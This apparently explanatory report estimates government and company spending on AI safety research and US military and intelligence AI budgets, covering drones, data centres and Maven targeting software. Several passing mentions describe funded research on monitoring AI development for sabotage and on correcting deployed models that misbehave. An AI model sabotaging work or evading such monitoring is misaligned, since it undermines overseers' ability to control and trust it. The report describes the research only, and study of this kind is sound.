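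The office buys much of its research from outside organisations. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, covering risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* explains that the group will supply the office with descriptions of how an attack might happen, tests based on them and assessments of advanced models.

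The safety unit's staff and this tender give a rough estimate of its cost. The low estimate is $9 million, based on 36 people at $150,000 each and a third of the tender being spent in one year. The high estimate is about $25 million, based on 40 people at IFP's figure of $350,000 each and the whole tender being spent in one year.

In 2024, Canada's government set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute. Singapore's institute grew out of a university centre that received S$50 million in 2022. Both sums include research, but the figures don't separate it from other spending. Japan's institute is part of a public information-technology agency and Korea's is part of a state research laboratory, so their costs are combined with those of larger organisations. The totals here exclude both institutes.

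### Comparing the national budgets

The table converts the figures to US dollars at $1.33 to the pound, $1.16 to the euro, 72 cents to the Canadian dollar and 78 cents to the Singapore dollar.

| Institute | Latest figure | Period | Rough cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m, planned | 2026/27 | $80m |
| US CAISI | $10m appropriation, plus part of a loan | FY2026 | $10–15m |
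| EU AI Office safety unit | Estimate from staff and tender | 2026 | $9–25m |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m, announced | Five years from 2024 | $7m |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50m, announced | From 2022, assuming five years | $8m |
| **Total** | | | **$114–135m** |

Britain accounts for well over half of the total, and its lead over the United States depends on which budget figures are compared. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. Both can be right, since Britain's £60 million for 2026/27 is eight times CAISI's $10 million appropriation, and its £66 million for 2025/26 is just under six times the $15 million that includes the loan.

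In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) ranked the funding that governments had announced for their institutes. The United States came last, with at most $10 million, below Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore. But the totals covered different lengths of time, and the centre had to assume five years for the EU. It acknowledged that counting by year would move the United States up to "middling at best". In the table above, which gives yearly figures, CAISI costs slightly more than the Canadian and Singaporean institutes. Its regular funding has not grown since 2024, so the higher ranking comes from the change in method. Relative to the size of its economy, the United States still spends far less than either country.

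### Public grants for research

Civilian governments also pay for safety research at universities and nonprofits. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million, and contributions from other governments, companies and foundations, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, have raised the total to £27 million. Counting the full amount as government spending would therefore include some corporate and philanthropic money.

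Headline figures can differ from the grants awarded, as Canada's contribution shows. CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the Canadian institute's research programme, committed $1 million to the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Four projects will each receive $165,000 for one year, a total of $660,000. If all four win a possible second year, the total will be $1.32 million. One project aims to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Another studies whether corrective training can be trusted once a deployed model has started to misbehave. Both are AI safety research in the narrow sense, and the Canadian institute's C$50 million may already cover the programme that funds them.

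The largest British AI safety programme is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million effort by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky science. It aims to produce mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within agreed limits in a particular use, such as running an electricity grid. Spread over four years, the programme would cost about £15 million a year, or 7% of the £220 million DSIT plans to give ARIA in 2026/27. Nearly all of this money is for research, unlike the testing institutes' funding.

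In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to give $20 million over two years through a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The first round, in 2023, awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Coefficient Giving supplied $5 million of the programme's money, which should be counted as foundation spending. The Senate's FY2027 bill would give NSF $8.8 billion for all of science, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. A programme of $10 million a year would be about 0.1% of that. NSF also funds research on reliability and security under other headings, which would count only under a broad definition of AI safety.

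Safeguarded AI would add about $20 million a year to the institutes' $114–135 million. Some of the Alignment Project's money is already in the British institute's budget, so only the rest would add to the total.

### What companies disclose

Companies' gifts to outside researchers are easier to trace than their internal spending. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund for safety research with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and its main supporters included the fund, Coefficient Giving and two other foundations. Adding FAR.AI's income to what its donors gave would count the same money twice.

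Far more safety work takes place inside the companies. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals with target dates in security, misuse prevention, alignment and policy. By January 2027, for example, the company wants a system that can investigate attempted misuse with little or no human help, and central records of all its critical AI development that AI can search for signs of sabotage. The roadmap gives no staff numbers, computing budget or spending. It does show that in May 2026 Anthropic delayed the first phase of its most experimental security projects by four and a half months to put the people and money into more basic improvements first.

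Google DeepMind researchers wrote in August 2024 that the company's team working on the safety and alignment of very advanced AI had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far in 2024, but they didn't give its size. At those rates, a team of 30 would have grown to 57, and a team of 100 to 190.

The best public headcount for OpenAI came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there. He told Fortune in 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI, and that departures had cut the number to about 16. That count is old, and it left out people working on the safety of existing products.

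### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point.

OpenAI promised a fifth of only the computing power it had already secured, which is less than the fifth of its total computing power that many people remember. The promise was also ambiguous, since it could have meant a fifth of the company's 2023 capacity in each of the four years or a single amount spread over all four. A hypothetical company that has 100 units of computing power in the first year and triples its supply every year shows how much this matters.

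| Year | Company's total | A fifth of the first year's supply, every year | The same amount spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |

Under either reading, the company could keep its promise while safety's share of its computing fell below 1%.

OpenAI does not seem to have kept even the smaller promise. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the matter then told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. They also said the company had not settled how to divide the promised amount over the four years.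 Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI published neither the total nor how much the team used.

### Why no audited safety figure exists

US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not to break it down by purpose. The same line can include the salaries of an alignment researcher and an engineer who makes training faster. Anthropic's stock market listing therefore does not require it to publish a safety budget. To check such a budget, an auditor would first need a definition of safety that other companies also used.

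Shared staff make such a definition hard to apply. Anthropic says many of its roadmap goals require different departments to work together. Counting only people with "safety" in their job titles would miss, for example, the engineers who secure model weights, but counting everyone who contributes would include much of the company.

Safety research and product development also share computing power. Researchers may test an alignment method during a training run that the company needed anyway, or study a model it had already built to sell. Filters that block requests for help with weapons use computing power every time a customer sends a message, which is a safety cost, but one closer to running a service than to research.

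Estimates of safety spending differ most for work that also improves the product. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a stage of training that makes its model both more helpful and less willing to assist criminals. Without the second aim, the stage would have cost $90 million. The company's safety department spent $2 million on it. Someone could reasonably report safety spending of $100 million, $10 million or $2 million. The $10 million figure is the most informative because it is what the company would save by dropping the safety aim, but only the company can estimate the cost of a training run that never took place. A company that wants to look careful also has a reason to report $100 million.

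### A range for company spending

AI companies disclose so little that an estimate of their safety spending has to start from guesses about staff, pay and computing. The following range covers safety research in the narrow sense at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined in 2026.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety researchers and engineers | 150 | 500 |
| Yearly cost of each | $0.5m | $1.5m |
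| Staff cost | $75m | $750m |
| Computing, relative to staff cost | 25% | 100% |
| **Total** | **$94m** | **$1,500m** |

The low staff figure assumes 50 people per company, somewhat more than the 30 Kokotajlo remembered at OpenAI. The high figure allows for several years of fast growth. Both costs per person are above IFP's $350,000 for a government expert because AI companies pay much more, often in shares. Including security, misuse prevention and policy staff would move the estimate towards the broad sense. Three times as many people at the same costs per person would make the range about $280 million to $4.5 billion.

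The guess about computing is the weakest. If each company spent $10 billion a year on computing and used 5% of it for safety research, that would total $1.5 billion, as much as the entire high estimate. At 20%, a single company would spend $2 billion. Actual spending could therefore exceed the high estimate. The companies could be spending less than the British and American institutes combined, or about as much as all the foundations. Knowing how many full-time safety staff each company has and what share of its computing they use would remove most of this uncertainty.

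## Military AI in the United States budget

The US Department of Defense (DOD) publishes far more about its AI spending than AI companies publish about their safety spending, but its yearly totals are hard to compare. DOD requested about $1.8 billion for AI in FY2025, $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in FY2026, and $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy in FY2027. Much of this apparent 57-fold increase comes from broader budget categories, which now include attack drones, leased logistics sites and defences against enemy drones. The $102.5 billion depended on a reconciliation bill that Congress did not pass, so by early December 2026 DOD had received none of it.

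### Three years of changing labels

The $1.8 billion for FY2025 was for work that DOD itself labelled as AI, not for whole weapons that use it. GovWin counted whole programmes for the same year and reached $20.9 billion, more than eleven times as much. DOD's own total rose by a smaller factor in each of the next two years.

DOD's FY2026 budget request gave AI and autonomy a dedicated line for the first time, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Of the $13.4 billion requested, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. These four categories made up about 90% of the total. Another $1.2 billion was for software and for making the different kinds of machine work together. Only $200 million was for AI and automation technologies.

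The money for software, integration and AI therefore came to $1.4 billion, less than the $1.8 billion DOD had requested for AI a year earlier. Other parts of the budget also fund AI, so DOD's AI spending may not have fallen, but the new headline figure is not evidence that it rose sevenfold.

The FY2027 budget has several overlapping totals. The $102.5 billion is one section of the $350 billion that the administration wanted through reconciliation. MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, which connects the sensors and weapons of different services. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), officials also told reporters about a record sum for drones and counter-drone weapons. It consists of $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance and $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone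 technology and systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside piloted fighters.

| Year | Label | Request | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 | AI | $1.8bn | Work that DOD labelled as AI |
| FY2025 | Programmes that use AI (GovWin's count) | $20.9bn | Full cost of each programme |
| FY2026 | AI and autonomy | $13.4bn | 90% drones and other uncrewed vehicles |
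| FY2027 | Next-generation technology and autonomy | $102.5bn | Drone Dominance and AI infrastructure |
| FY2027 | AI and joint command and control | $58.5bn | AI infrastructure and command software |
| FY2027 | Drones and counter-drone weapons | $74.6bn | Drone Dominance and related weapons |

The three FY2027 totals add up to about $236 billion, but that sum includes Drone Dominance and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure twice. Without the repeats, the total is at most $136 billion.

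Drone funding also grew less than the headlines suggest. The $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance is four times the $13.4 billion for FY2026, but it includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones, which DOD counted separately in FY2026. Removing that leaves $39.2 billion, about three times the FY2026 figure. Also removing $13.5 billion for a logistics network, which had no counterpart in the FY2026 breakdown, leaves $25.7 billion, a little under twice the FY2026 figure. The full increase in drone spending may be larger, because some of the separate $21 billion also pays for uncrewed aircraft.

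The FY2027 request also covers more than a year of work. DOD describes Drone Dominance as a multi-year investment, and MeriTalk describes the AI infrastructure the same way. These two items account for 97% of the $102.5 billion. If DOD spread that money evenly over four years, about as long as it has to obligate the 2025 reconciliation money, it would spend about $26 billion a year, roughly twice the FY2026 request for AI and autonomy.

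### Drone Dominance

The comptroller (chief financial official) of the Department of War, the administration's new name for DOD, broke down the $102.5 billion in the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The drone money has five parts.

| Part | Request | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.85bn | Uncrewed systems for air, land, the sea surface and underwater |
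| Counter-drone defences | $14.40bn | Interceptors and fixed and mobile defences, covering more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.53bn | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms, commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.50bn | Software and controls that let uncrewed systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.32bn | Personnel, exercises, system integration and upkeep |
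| **Total** | **$53.60bn** | |

Collaborative autonomy is the only part that is mainly AI. It includes "intent-based tasking", in which an operator sets a goal and the machines work out how to reach it. Developers would test the software on real drones during development and revise it based on operators' feedback. This part makes up 8% of the drone money, but it is two and a half times DOD's whole AI request for FY2025.

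The asset purchases are harder to classify because the public budget does not separate drones that soldiers steer by radio, which need little or no AI, from drones that find their own targets, which need a good deal. Prices give a rough idea of how much of the money could go to AI. According to Military Times, the Army expects $1 billion to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each, including the hardware.

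It would also be wrong to count none of the drone purchases as AI, because a cheap drone can still run sophisticated software that DOD paid for under another heading. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* said DOD was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its policy on autonomous weapons was not designed for. The best measure would be the extra cost of making each drone autonomous, but the budget does not include that figure.

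The other three parts are less clearly AI spending. Counter-drone defences may use AI to spot and track incoming aircraft, but interceptors and other equipment probably account for most of the $14.4 billion. The logistics money would mostly go to renting sites and buying containers to keep drones supplied under attack. The force generation money would pay for the people who operate the drones and plan their missions.

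DOD nevertheless put the whole $53.6 billion in a single research and development line for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which it set up in 2025 to continue an earlier effort to buy thousands of cheap drones quickly. The group received $225.9 million in FY2026. Its total FY2027 request, including about $1 billion in the regular budget, is $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much.

Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees force structure and resources, told reporters that research money suited the group because drone technology changes within weeks. He said DOD can buy equipment with research money but typically does not use it to buy a large number of one item. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the military services would carry out many of the programmes. Much of the $54.6 billion would therefore pass through the group to other parts of DOD.

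This choice of account could badly distort a comparison between military AI research and AI safety research. Taking the military total from DOD's research accounts would mean counting interceptors and leased logistics sites as research. The effect is large because the group's line is more than half of the $100.5 billion in research money that DOD requested for its defence-wide agencies through reconciliation.

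### AI infrastructure and two smaller programmes

DOD calls its $46 billion data-centre plan "sovereign AI infrastructure". Its offices have been buying their own clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models, as they needed them. The comptroller's document describes this as inefficient and unaffordable, and proposes a shared system. Large regional centres inside and outside the continental United States would train models and support the military's regional commands, and smaller computers in containers would go to units in the field.

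The plan mainly calls for government ownership, but some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run. It also covers investment with other government agencies. Their use of the system could make it harder to separate military AI spending from the intelligence agencies' AI spending, which is budgeted separately.

The infrastructure clearly counts as AI spending, although the money would go to chips and buildings rather than research. It is easy to miss in the accounts because only $4.2 billion, or 9% of the programme, is in a budget line with AI in its title. That money is for equipment at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs DOD's networks. Another $12.3 billion is operating money for the same agency. DOD put the remaining $29.5 billion in a general line for major equipment, which also holds $1 billion for an investment fund covering everything from critical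 minerals to AI hardware.

Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence". The details are classified, and the only public description of its purpose is that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The money is in a research line for joint operations, so its label is the only public evidence that it is for AI.

The last $500 million is for what DOD calls pace-setting projects. These would use AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance, and help expand DOD's data, models and AI staff. They are the smallest item in the section and among the easiest to classify as AI.

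### How much of the $102.5 billion is AI

The size of the US military AI budget depends on how much supporting equipment is counted. The table starts with the items most closely tied to AI and adds the others step by step.

| What counts as AI | Total | Share of the section |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy software, AI-enabled deterrence and pace-setting projects | $7.4bn | 7% |
| The same, plus AI infrastructure | $53.4bn | 52% |
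| The same, plus purchases of uncrewed systems | $70.3bn | 69% |
| Everything in the section | $102.5bn | 100% |

The $7.4 billion is probably too low for most purposes, because it leaves out the computers needed to develop and run AI. Comparing it with AI safety research funding would also be inconsistent, since estimates of safety spending usually include the researchers' computing. The $53.4 billion is a better estimate of what DOD wanted for AI from this section, though DOD may also use the servers for other work. The $70.3 billion is a better measure of funding for autonomous weapons than for AI, since it includes the full price of every drone.

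None of these totals covers all military AI in the FY2027 request. The rest of the budget includes the Maven Smart System, software that uses AI to help staff analyse intelligence and choose targets. It also includes the collaborative combat aircraft and AI research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious projects for the whole department. MeriTalk's total for AI and joint command and control includes up to $12.5 billion beyond the AI infrastructure, but command systems include radios and networks as well as AI.

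### A $50 billion double count

At an Army conference on October 14, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. Military Times reported that this was separate from DOD's FY2027 budget request, and that the request included $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. Adding the two figures would suggest that DOD wanted about $104 billion for drones.

The $50 billion and $53.6 billion figures describe the same money. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that the $50 billion was "in the reconciliation bill" and would go partly to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The comptroller's document lists the $53.6 billion under the same group in the reconciliation request. It also lists every item in the $350 billion, and no other item for autonomous systems is of that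 size.

The figures are easy to confuse because DOD's "budget request" can mean either the regular request or the regular request plus reconciliation. The comptroller's document calls the reconciliation part "mandatory", while Hegseth and most reporters call it "reconciliation". Military Times noted that the budget request did not establish whether the two sums were the same, but the budget lines in the comptroller's document do. Before adding two defence figures, it helps to check which bill would provide each one and which office would receive it.

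Hegseth also compared the $50 billion with $1.2 billion for autonomy in the 2025 reconciliation law, which suggests a fortyfold increase. The increase is less than fourfold from DOD's whole FY2026 request for AI and autonomy, which was $13.4 billion.

### What Congress did with the request

In February 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House and Senate armed services committees, Mike Rogers and Roger Wicker, at first supported an even larger reconciliation bill, with $450 billion for defence, according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026). Mitch McConnell, the Republican chairman of the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, wanted most or all of the money in the regular budget instead. Chris Coons, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said DOD should first explain how it was spending the $150 billion it had received in 2025.

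MeriTalk reported that the House's version of the annual defence authorization act, released in May, left out the $350 billion. In June McConnell and Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said they did not think the Senate would pass a defence reconciliation bill. President Trump responded by calling on Republicans to pass one immediately.

Emil Michael, DOD's chief technology officer, said that month that if reconciliation failed, DOD would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to protect its drone purchases. Even then, he said, it would buy fewer drones and build what he calls its "AI arsenal" more slowly (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Congress would have to approve any large shift of this kind, because appropriations laws set the amounts for each account.

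The House's regular spending bill does little to replace the reconciliation money. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the bill provides $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about what the group requested in the regular budget. It also provides $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates defences against drones, and $5.1 billion for DARPA. The committee promises "maximum support" for applied AI in its summary but doesn't give a sum.

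The House bill would also let Hegseth cut $1 billion from across DOD on the assumption that AI tools will make up the difference, according to Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, who reject that assumption. The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 in June, after adding a requirement to scrutinise proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

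Senate appropriators offered more for drones in November, but still only a small part of the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and an additional $2 billion for the counter-drone task force. If the $3 billion comes on top of the group's regular request, the group would receive about $4 billion, or 7% of the $54.6 billion DOD requested. The bill's text is marked as a draft for markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

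The draft probably includes very little of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. New multi-year contracts for munitions take $40.6 billion, the Golden Dome missile defence programme $9.4 billion and the F-35 fighter $5.7 billion. The additions for the autonomous warfare group and the counter-drone task force, plus $5.3 billion that MeriTalk reports for two space programmes, total $10.3 billion. If all of this came out of the nearly $69 billion that the draft moves from the reconciliation request, only about $3 billion is left for anything else that moved, including AI infrastructure.

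The committee objected more to how the administration wanted to fund these programmes than to the programmes themselves. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, companies will not invest in new factories and research without steady yearly orders, which a single large payment does not provide. The committee also pointed out that DOD had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. That record suggests that DOD could not have spent the whole $102.5 billion quickly even if Congress had provided it.

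After the Republicans lost the midterm elections, hopes for the reconciliation bill faded further. Rogers said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and suggested a version with about $100 billion for defence had a better chance, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. Even if Congress had passed the smaller bill and put all its defence money into technology and autonomy, that would not have covered the $102.5 billion. Munitions, shipbuilding and missile defence would also have competed for the money.

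### The December deadline

In early December, Congress was still negotiating what would follow the stopgap expiring on December 11. By late November, the House had passed only three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to Akin. CBS News wrote in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* that another stopgap looked inevitable.

The White House asked for the next stopgap to run until March 31, with exceptions for programmes that needed more than last year's funding. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists Golden Dome, submarines, munitions and a new battleship among the exceptions, but no AI or drone programme. If Congress simply extends FY2026 funding levels, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group will have about $226 million a year, less than 0.5% of its request.

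A wider deal could change that for some programmes. On December 3 the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining a stopgap with the annual defence authorization act in one bill, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Democrats wanted the deal to restrict the war with Iran. One option would limit new munitions money to defensive weapons such as interceptors and counter-drone systems, according to Reuters' *Hegseth urges Congress to back Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense request*. That money could help pay for the counter-drone part of Drone Dominance, but not for attack drones or data centres.

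DOD has not lowered its ambitions. Hegseth said on December 5 that $1.5 trillion was "a bare minimum" for defence in FY2027, and cited drones and AI among the reasons. Todd Harrison, a defence budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said there was "zero" chance that Congress would approve even the $1.15 trillion in the regular part of the request.

DOD also plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and Hegseth has said some of the drone money would go to it. Support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If lawmakers reject the command, DOD could still buy the drones through the existing group or the military services.

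### Whether DOD can count its own AI projects

Even after Congress provides money, DOD may struggle to work out how much of it pays for AI. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found DOD's inventory of AI projects incomplete. The inventory listed at least 685 projects in April 2021. An inventory with the same gaps would leave out the $12.3 billion of operating money in the AI infrastructure request, and probably the $2.4 billion for classified AI-enabled deterrence. Together these are more than eight times DOD's entire AI request for FY2025.

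GAO reported in December 2023 that DOD had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, so the staff costs of AI work are also hard to estimate. A programme manager who spends one day a week on an AI project could count as one AI worker, a fifth of one or none.

These problems are part of a wider weakness in DOD's accounts. DOD does not expect to pass a full financial audit until the end of 2028, and its FY2027 request includes $1.7 billion for work towards that goal. A clean audit would show that DOD's overall financial statements were reliable, but to calculate a total for AI, DOD would also need one definition of AI and a rule for dividing the cost of systems that only partly use it.

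Budget requests remain the main public source on military AI spending. Calculating what DOD actually spent on AI and autonomy in FY2026 would require combining the accounts of several services and agencies, each with its own programmes and contracts.

### Contracts with AI companies

DOD's direct contracts with the companies that build the most advanced AI models are small compared with its budget requests. In June 2025, it gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for both combat and office work. The following month, it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The four contracts total at most $800 million, less than 2% of the $46 billion request for AI infrastructure.

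These values are ceilings, the most DOD could pay under each contract. When DOD signed the OpenAI contract, it obligated just under $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling. It could add more as work went on, but it did not have to reach the ceiling. Counting all four contracts as $800 million of spending in 2025 would therefore overstate what the companies received, perhaps many times over.

Direct contracts leave out some military use of these companies' models, because DOD can also get access through a cloud provider or a software contractor. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic agreed to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service and the software company Palantir. Palantir also supplies the Maven Smart System, and in May 2025 DOD raised the ceiling on that contract to nearly $1.3 billion, more than the four AI companies' ceilings combined.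 An outsider cannot tell from the contract's value how much goes to AI models and how much to Palantir's own software and staff.

Adding contract values to a budget total would also count the same money twice, because DOD pays its contractors with money that Congress has already provided. A $2 million payment to OpenAI is part of the research budget for that year. Contracts are more useful for showing who receives the money. The companies' share could increase greatly if Congress funds the AI infrastructure plan, since part of the $46 billion is for facilities that contractors would own and run.

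## AI in intelligence budgets

US intelligence agencies use AI, but no public document shows how much they spend on it. The government publishes two yearly totals for intelligence, called toplines, and keeps nearly all the detail secret. For FY2026, Congress provided $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program and $30.9 billion for the Military Intelligence Program. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* gives the National Intelligence Program figure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies and offices, gives earlier years in *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*.

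| Programme | FY2025, provided | FY2026, requested | FY2026, provided | FY2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | $73.3bn | $81.9bn | $78.1bn | $81.9bn |
| Military | $27.8bn | $33.6bn | $30.9bn | $50.0bn |
| **Both** | **$101.1bn** | **$115.5bn** | **$109.0bn** | **$131.9bn** |

The military intelligence request for FY2027 is 62% higher than the amount Congress provided for FY2026. AI may account for some of the increase, but the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives only the total and a statement that the request fits the secretary's priorities. It does not show how much of the $50 billion depended on the failed reconciliation bill.

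### What the two programmes pay for

The national programme pays for intelligence, such as satellite imagery, that serves policymakers or more than one department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024), the programme covers the whole cost of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and ODNI. It also covers the strategic work of agencies inside DOD, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery.

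The military programme pays for intelligence that commanders need for operations. NSA, NGA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, draw on both programmes. Either programme or both could therefore fund an AI system at NGA.

Some intelligence spending falls outside both toplines. The military programme excludes equipment whose main purpose is not intelligence, such as the Reaper, a drone that carries out air strikes and also films the ground. Software for a Reaper's cameras may therefore count as a weapons cost even if analysts rely on the video.

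### Why only the totals are public

Until 2007, the U.S. government normally kept even the national intelligence total secret. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, argued in 1999 that year-to-year changes in the total would show foreign governments how satisfied Congress was with American intelligence work, and so help them frustrate it. The 9/11 Commission thought that the total gave away little about sources and methods, and that the public could not hold the agencies to account without it. But it accepted that more detailed figures could damage national security.

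Congress followed the commission's advice. The U.S. Code's *Availability to public of certain intelligence funding information* requires the president to publish the total requested for the national programme when the budget goes to Congress. Within 30 days after the end of the fiscal year, the director of national intelligence must publish the total that Congress provided. The law also lets the president waive or postpone either disclosure by telling the intelligence committees that it would damage national security, and keep the detailed reasons classified.

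No law requires DOD to publish the total budget for the military intelligence programme, but it has done so every year since 2010. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a choice by the secretary of defense. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019 to require a published total for each intelligence agency, but none became law.

Tenet's argument probably applies more strongly to an AI figure than to the total budget. A rival who saw a sudden rise in AI spending would learn what kind of capability the agencies were building, while a rise in the total could pay for anything from satellites to salaries.

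### How the toplines overlap with the defence budget

Most intelligence money is already inside the defence budget, where the government originally put it for secrecy. All of the military programme's money is DOD money, as is much of the national programme's, because DOD's intelligence agencies receive a large part of it. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the two programmes together have equalled about 11% of national defence spending for a decade.

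Most of the $131.9 billion requested for intelligence in FY2027 is already in the $1.45 trillion defence request, so adding the two figures would count that money twice. Only the part of the national intelligence programme outside the defence budget would add to the total, and the government does not publish its size.

The risk of double counting is smaller for a military AI total built from individual public budget lines, such as the $53.4 billion for AI software and infrastructure in DOD's FY2027 technology request. One could reasonably add an estimate of secret intelligence AI spending to that total, but some overlap might remain, because intelligence agencies may share in the infrastructure plan and the classified "AI-enabled deterrence" money may be part of the military intelligence request.

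### Maven as an intelligence programme

Project Maven is the best-documented case of AI in American intelligence, and its history shows how hard it is to separate intelligence spending from other military spending. DOD's intelligence office started the project in 2017, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the think tank CSIS. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven used AI to find and label objects in the footage.

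In 2022, DOD split the project. NGA took over the imagery work, including the AI models that recognise objects. DOD's Chief Digital and AI Office, which is not an intelligence agency, paid for licences to the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that displays the results. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered DOD to move oversight of the software entirely to the AI office and made the software a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in DOD's budget. The aim was "stable funding", according to the memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

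The software's purpose had also changed. A user can now select a target that the AI has found, compare the aircraft that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. CSIS reports that US forces used the software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If DOD now funds it as a command system, that money may no longer be counted in the intelligence totals, even though analysts still use the software.

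The largest Maven contract began with a ceiling of $480 million in May 2024, and DOD added $795 million a year later without changing the May 2029 end date, according to *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025). The full ceiling would average about $255 million a year over five years. The contract mainly serves military commands. NGA bought access for its own analysts through a separate $28 million contract, which its director, Frank Whitworth, described to MeriTalk. That figure is the clearest published price for AI at an intelligence agency, but it does not show which of the two programmes paid.

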